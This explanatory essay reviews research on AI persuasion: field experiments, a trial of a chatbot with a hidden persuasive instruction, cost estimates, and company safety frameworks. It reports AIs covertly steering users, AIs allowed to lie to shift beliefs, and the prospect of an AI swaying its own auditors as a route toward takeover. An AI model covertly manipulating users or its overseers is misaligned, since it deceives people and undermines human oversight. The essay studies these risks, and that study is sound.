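Nobody has found an effective covert campaign, but how strongly this suggests that none exists depends on how likely one would be to come to light. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that one is under way. Finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 2% if such campaigns come to light 90% of the time, but only to 15% if they come to light 30% of the time.

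*AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data-driven strategy while relying heavily on digital advertising and voters' social media data, and that this reliance became known only after the vote. The article suggests that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms could take as long to become known.

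The Zurich experiment is a more direct example. According to the researchers, no ChangeMyView user raised a concern over four months that comments from the experiment's accounts might be AI-written, even though the forum is full of people who look for flaws in arguments. The researchers planned from the start to disclose the experiment, but people running a real influence campaign would have no reason to disclose it.

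## Arguments about how far a persuasive AI could alter human decisions

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence. Tadepalli, who quotes the post, replies that AIs can out-debate people but can't make them listen. Simon agrees that being persuasive is the easy part, and says that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder.

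The two sides disagree partly about what counts as persuasion. If it means winning over strangers who have agreed to a text conversation, AI already beats the experts it has faced, and Altman was arguably right. A broader meaning, getting people to do what one wants, also includes attracting attention and earning trust, and AI's record by that standard is much weaker. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses the broader meaning and puts today's AI between the median person and the median professional. Linch gives the experiments less weight than the apparent scarcity of AI persuasion in the world.

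But Altman's claim was about the future. Linch's *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) argues that AI could soon become much more persuasive than the best human persuaders. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* gives one reason to expect this. Many ways of persuading people work only after a lot of refinement for a particular type of person, and no human has enough conversations to do this, whereas an AI could learn from millions. The evidence for this is mixed so far. Researchers made a small model much more persuasive by letting a second model, trained on past conversations, choose its replies, but the AI trained on successful ChangeMyView comments did worse than the others.

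Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any psychological tricks. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to show them that it is in their interest, which is easiest when it is true. A very capable AI could be better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the listener and the AI's owner. Binder compares this to a trader who stands ready to buy and sell shares and takes a small cut, leaving both buyer and seller better off. The argument is good for purchases and business deals but weaker for elections, because one person's vote hardly affects that person's own interests.

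### A large effect on very few people

Suppose a campaign has an AI text a million people about a policy, and 1.7% reply, as in the campaign Tadepalli describes. If everyone who replied moved 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, as people did in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, the average shift across the million would be 0.017 × 14, or about 0.24 points. The table shows what happens if most people who reply soon leave the conversation, and if the effect then fades as it did in the contest, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

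| Assumption | Average shift among everyone texted |
|---|---|
| 1.7% reply and all of them move 14 points | 0.24 points |
| Only 15% of those who reply stay, and the rest don't move | 0.04 points |
| The effect fades over several months | 0.005 points |

These figures come from different groups in different situations, so they illustrate the problem but can't be used to predict what a campaign would achieve. The reply rate is for American voters who received unsolicited texts, while the 14 points are for British people whom researchers paid to discuss policies. People who answer a political text may be supporters who can't be persuaded much further, or opponents who want to insult the candidate. The 15% is the midpoint of a second-hand estimate of how many stayed for an hour or more. The British conversations typically took 14 minutes, so more people may have stayed long enough for one of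 that length. The effect would also have less time to fade if the election were a week after the conversation.

Still, better arguments alone could move the average by at most 1.7 points, and only if every reply ended with someone going from total opposition to total support. To move it further, the AI would have to get more people to reply.

Even when AI is cheap to run, getting people's attention can be expensive. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta adverts for an unpaid chat with their bot and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising and about 5 cents to run the AI. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, depending on how they recruited people, and $100 with YouTube adverts.

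This comparison favours the chatbot because the team assumed that it would work as well outside the survey as in it, and that adverts would keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest guess from the experts they consulted. At the median guess of 14%, the adverts would cost about $7 per voter.

### When people come to the chatbot

Hundreds of millions of people open a chatbot every week without any campaign contacting them, whereas the calculation assumes that an AI has to find and contact people itself. Many of these users want advice and presumably think the chatbot is worth asking. Tadepalli's evidence is mostly about messages nobody requested, so it provides little information about them.

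In the eight-week trial of a chatbot with a hidden instruction, users' attention gave the chatbot little influence, because they seldom raised the subject and a sentence or two had little effect when they did. Kalla and colleagues cite figures in which only 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. They also found a sign that arguing more forcefully would have put users off. They had an AI answer opening messages from the trial again, this time with instructions to persuade openly. A program that predicts which answers users will prefer scored these replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the stealthy ones.

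The trial is less reassuring about people who raise the subject themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to have an operation has already chosen the topic and will probably read a long answer. When the same researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favored one side, the participants' views did shift.

A chatbot can also talk to the same person repeatedly. In Chen and colleagues' tuition study, an effect of 13 points shrank to about 5 in a month. Suppose a chatbot had the same conversation every month, and each one added 13 points that faded at the same rate. The total just after a conversation would approach 13 + 5 + 1.9 + …, or about 21 points, and would fall to about 8 before the next one. Later conversations would probably add less, since the person would already have heard the best arguments. Weekly surveys in the eight-week trial showed no sign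 that the effect was building up, but participants had too few persuasive conversations for this to be a good test.

Over a longer period, people would also hear from rival persuaders, including other chatbots. They might come to distrust the chatbot as well, though the evidence that this would protect them is weak. Users in the trial became slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that research hasn't found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

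### Close votes and small groups

Kalla and colleagues acknowledge that a small shift can decide a close election. Chen and colleagues estimated that if 130 million Americans saw the Meta advert that offered a dollar for a chat, the conversations would produce about 57,000 votes. Those votes could matter if enough of them were in closely fought states.

But a campaign has to expect its rival to use the same technology. If both sides text the same million voters and each wins over 2,200 of them, the gains cancel out. Prior attitudes also limit the gains, because by the end of a close race most voters have chosen a side and heard the main arguments.

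Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying persuasive AI could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for. The contest would then be unfair even if all sides had equal access to the AI. More hopefully, they also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents.

The claim that AI can't make people listen is weakest when a few people make the decision and their job requires them to listen. A judge has to read the filings, and an engineer checking whether an AI system is safe has to read what it writes. Low reply rates don't protect these decisions from AI persuasion. Changing one person's mind can change the result when a committee is split five to four.

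Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI with harmful goals could sway the people auditing it. Tadepalli describes a related fear that an AI unable to act in the world by itself yet could convince people to act for it. Linch considers superhuman manipulation a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover.

Officials are harder to persuade than most people in some ways. They often know the subject well, and in the British contest AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). A judge also hears from the other side's lawyers, though an engineer auditing an AI may not hear an opposing case unless someone arranges one. None of the experiments tested AI on people making official decisions, so it isn't clear how well these protections work.

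### Four kinds of target

How much a persuasive AI can achieve depends heavily on whom it is talking to and what its owner wants from them.

The best evidence on persuading a mass public comes from campaign texts and the eight-week trial, and it suggests that the effects are small. But these tests cover only messages to individuals. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out AI that controls what a platform recommends, and Chen and colleagues say that flooding social media might cost less than holding conversations. An AI could use either method to influence many people without getting any of them to reply.

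A committed opponent is unlikely to start a conversation but may be easier to persuade than expected once it begins. In the British contest, AI persuaded 48% of the people who had opposed its position. Its lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who started out less favourable, though people who already agreed had less room to move. However, Kalla and colleagues' overt conversation about basic income seemed to have a slightly smaller effect on people with stronger views, though this result depended on how they analysed the data.

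Tadepalli suspects that people who volunteer for these studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly. If so, the studies provide little evidence about real partisans. Most of Tomaino's participants also saw little point in arguing with an AI. Partisans may be keener to win the argument, and those who are would probably resist more.

An undecided person who asks for advice is willing to engage and to change their mind. The closest evidence on how far AI could sway such a person comes from people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Most of the AIs that were allowed to lie shifted their belief by about 12 to 25 points in whichever direction the researchers chose. This is worrying, but the participants had little at stake. Someone deciding where to put their savings has more reason to check the advice or ask a second chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded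 people to make purchases, but we can't tell from that how a chatbot with a hidden aim would affect larger decisions.

People who support a cause but haven't acted on it need a prompt more than an argument. In the petition experiments, the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, though signing took little effort.

### Costly decisions and long relationships

Giving away part of a £1 bonus may be weak evidence about real donations, as Linch points out, and even weaker evidence about whether an AI could get someone to leave a job or a marriage. People think harder about such decisions and have more time to ask others, so a clever conversation may influence them less.

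Binder's argument suggests that an AI could still have a lot of influence over high-stakes decisions if it found options that really were good for the person making them. Those options could harm other people. A bribe, for example, benefits both the person who pays it and the official who takes it, but leaves everyone else worse off.

Long relationships are the other big gap in the evidence. Participants in Kalla and colleagues' trial used the chatbot for only about four weeks before it began trying to persuade them. In that time, their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a 5-point scale. The hidden arguments later had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the chatbot and 0.021 among those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

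Phelps-Roper left her church after years of contact with people she had come to like. An AI companion could keep up that kind of contact with millions of people at once. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust and grow attached to them, though they note that keeping people talking for so long would be expensive. That expense would matter less to a company whose customers already pay to talk to its AI.

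Existing relationships could also favour humans. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human strangers, and they caution that its advantage may not hold against a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts.

### What developers do about persuasion

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they look for in their models and how they respond. OpenAI's first version tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

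OpenAI's new list includes only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that much of the problem needed solutions at the level of society. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, rejects this reasoning. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe says OpenAI appeared to be "shifting its approach". The experiments partly support OpenAI, because most changes of attitude fade within months, but an election result remains after the attitudes that produced it have faded.

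OpenAI now covers persuasion again under the name "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks listed in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its examples of harmful manipulation include influence operations and election interference. OpenAI defines three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring models for manipulation after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

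Google DeepMind has put more emphasis on testing and has added harmful manipulation to the abilities for which it sets a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* still includes the category. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that version, the framework relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

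Google DeepMind (2026) also calls its manipulation level exploratory, but describes a detailed testing method. Researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to one of two kinds of AI steering or to a comparison without AI, and then measure their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. This is better than asking people how persuasive a message seems, which was OpenAI's main method for assessing an earlier model, o1. Chen and colleagues point out such ratings rarely match a message's actual effect.

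A test on recruited participants, like other survey experiments, can't show how many people a model would reach. Monitoring can show this, but only on the company's own services and only once the model is in use. Kalla and colleagues want evaluations to measure both how persuasive content is and how often it reaches people in ordinary use. Neither measure would help much with an AI that sways its own auditors, since such an AI would need to reach only a few people.
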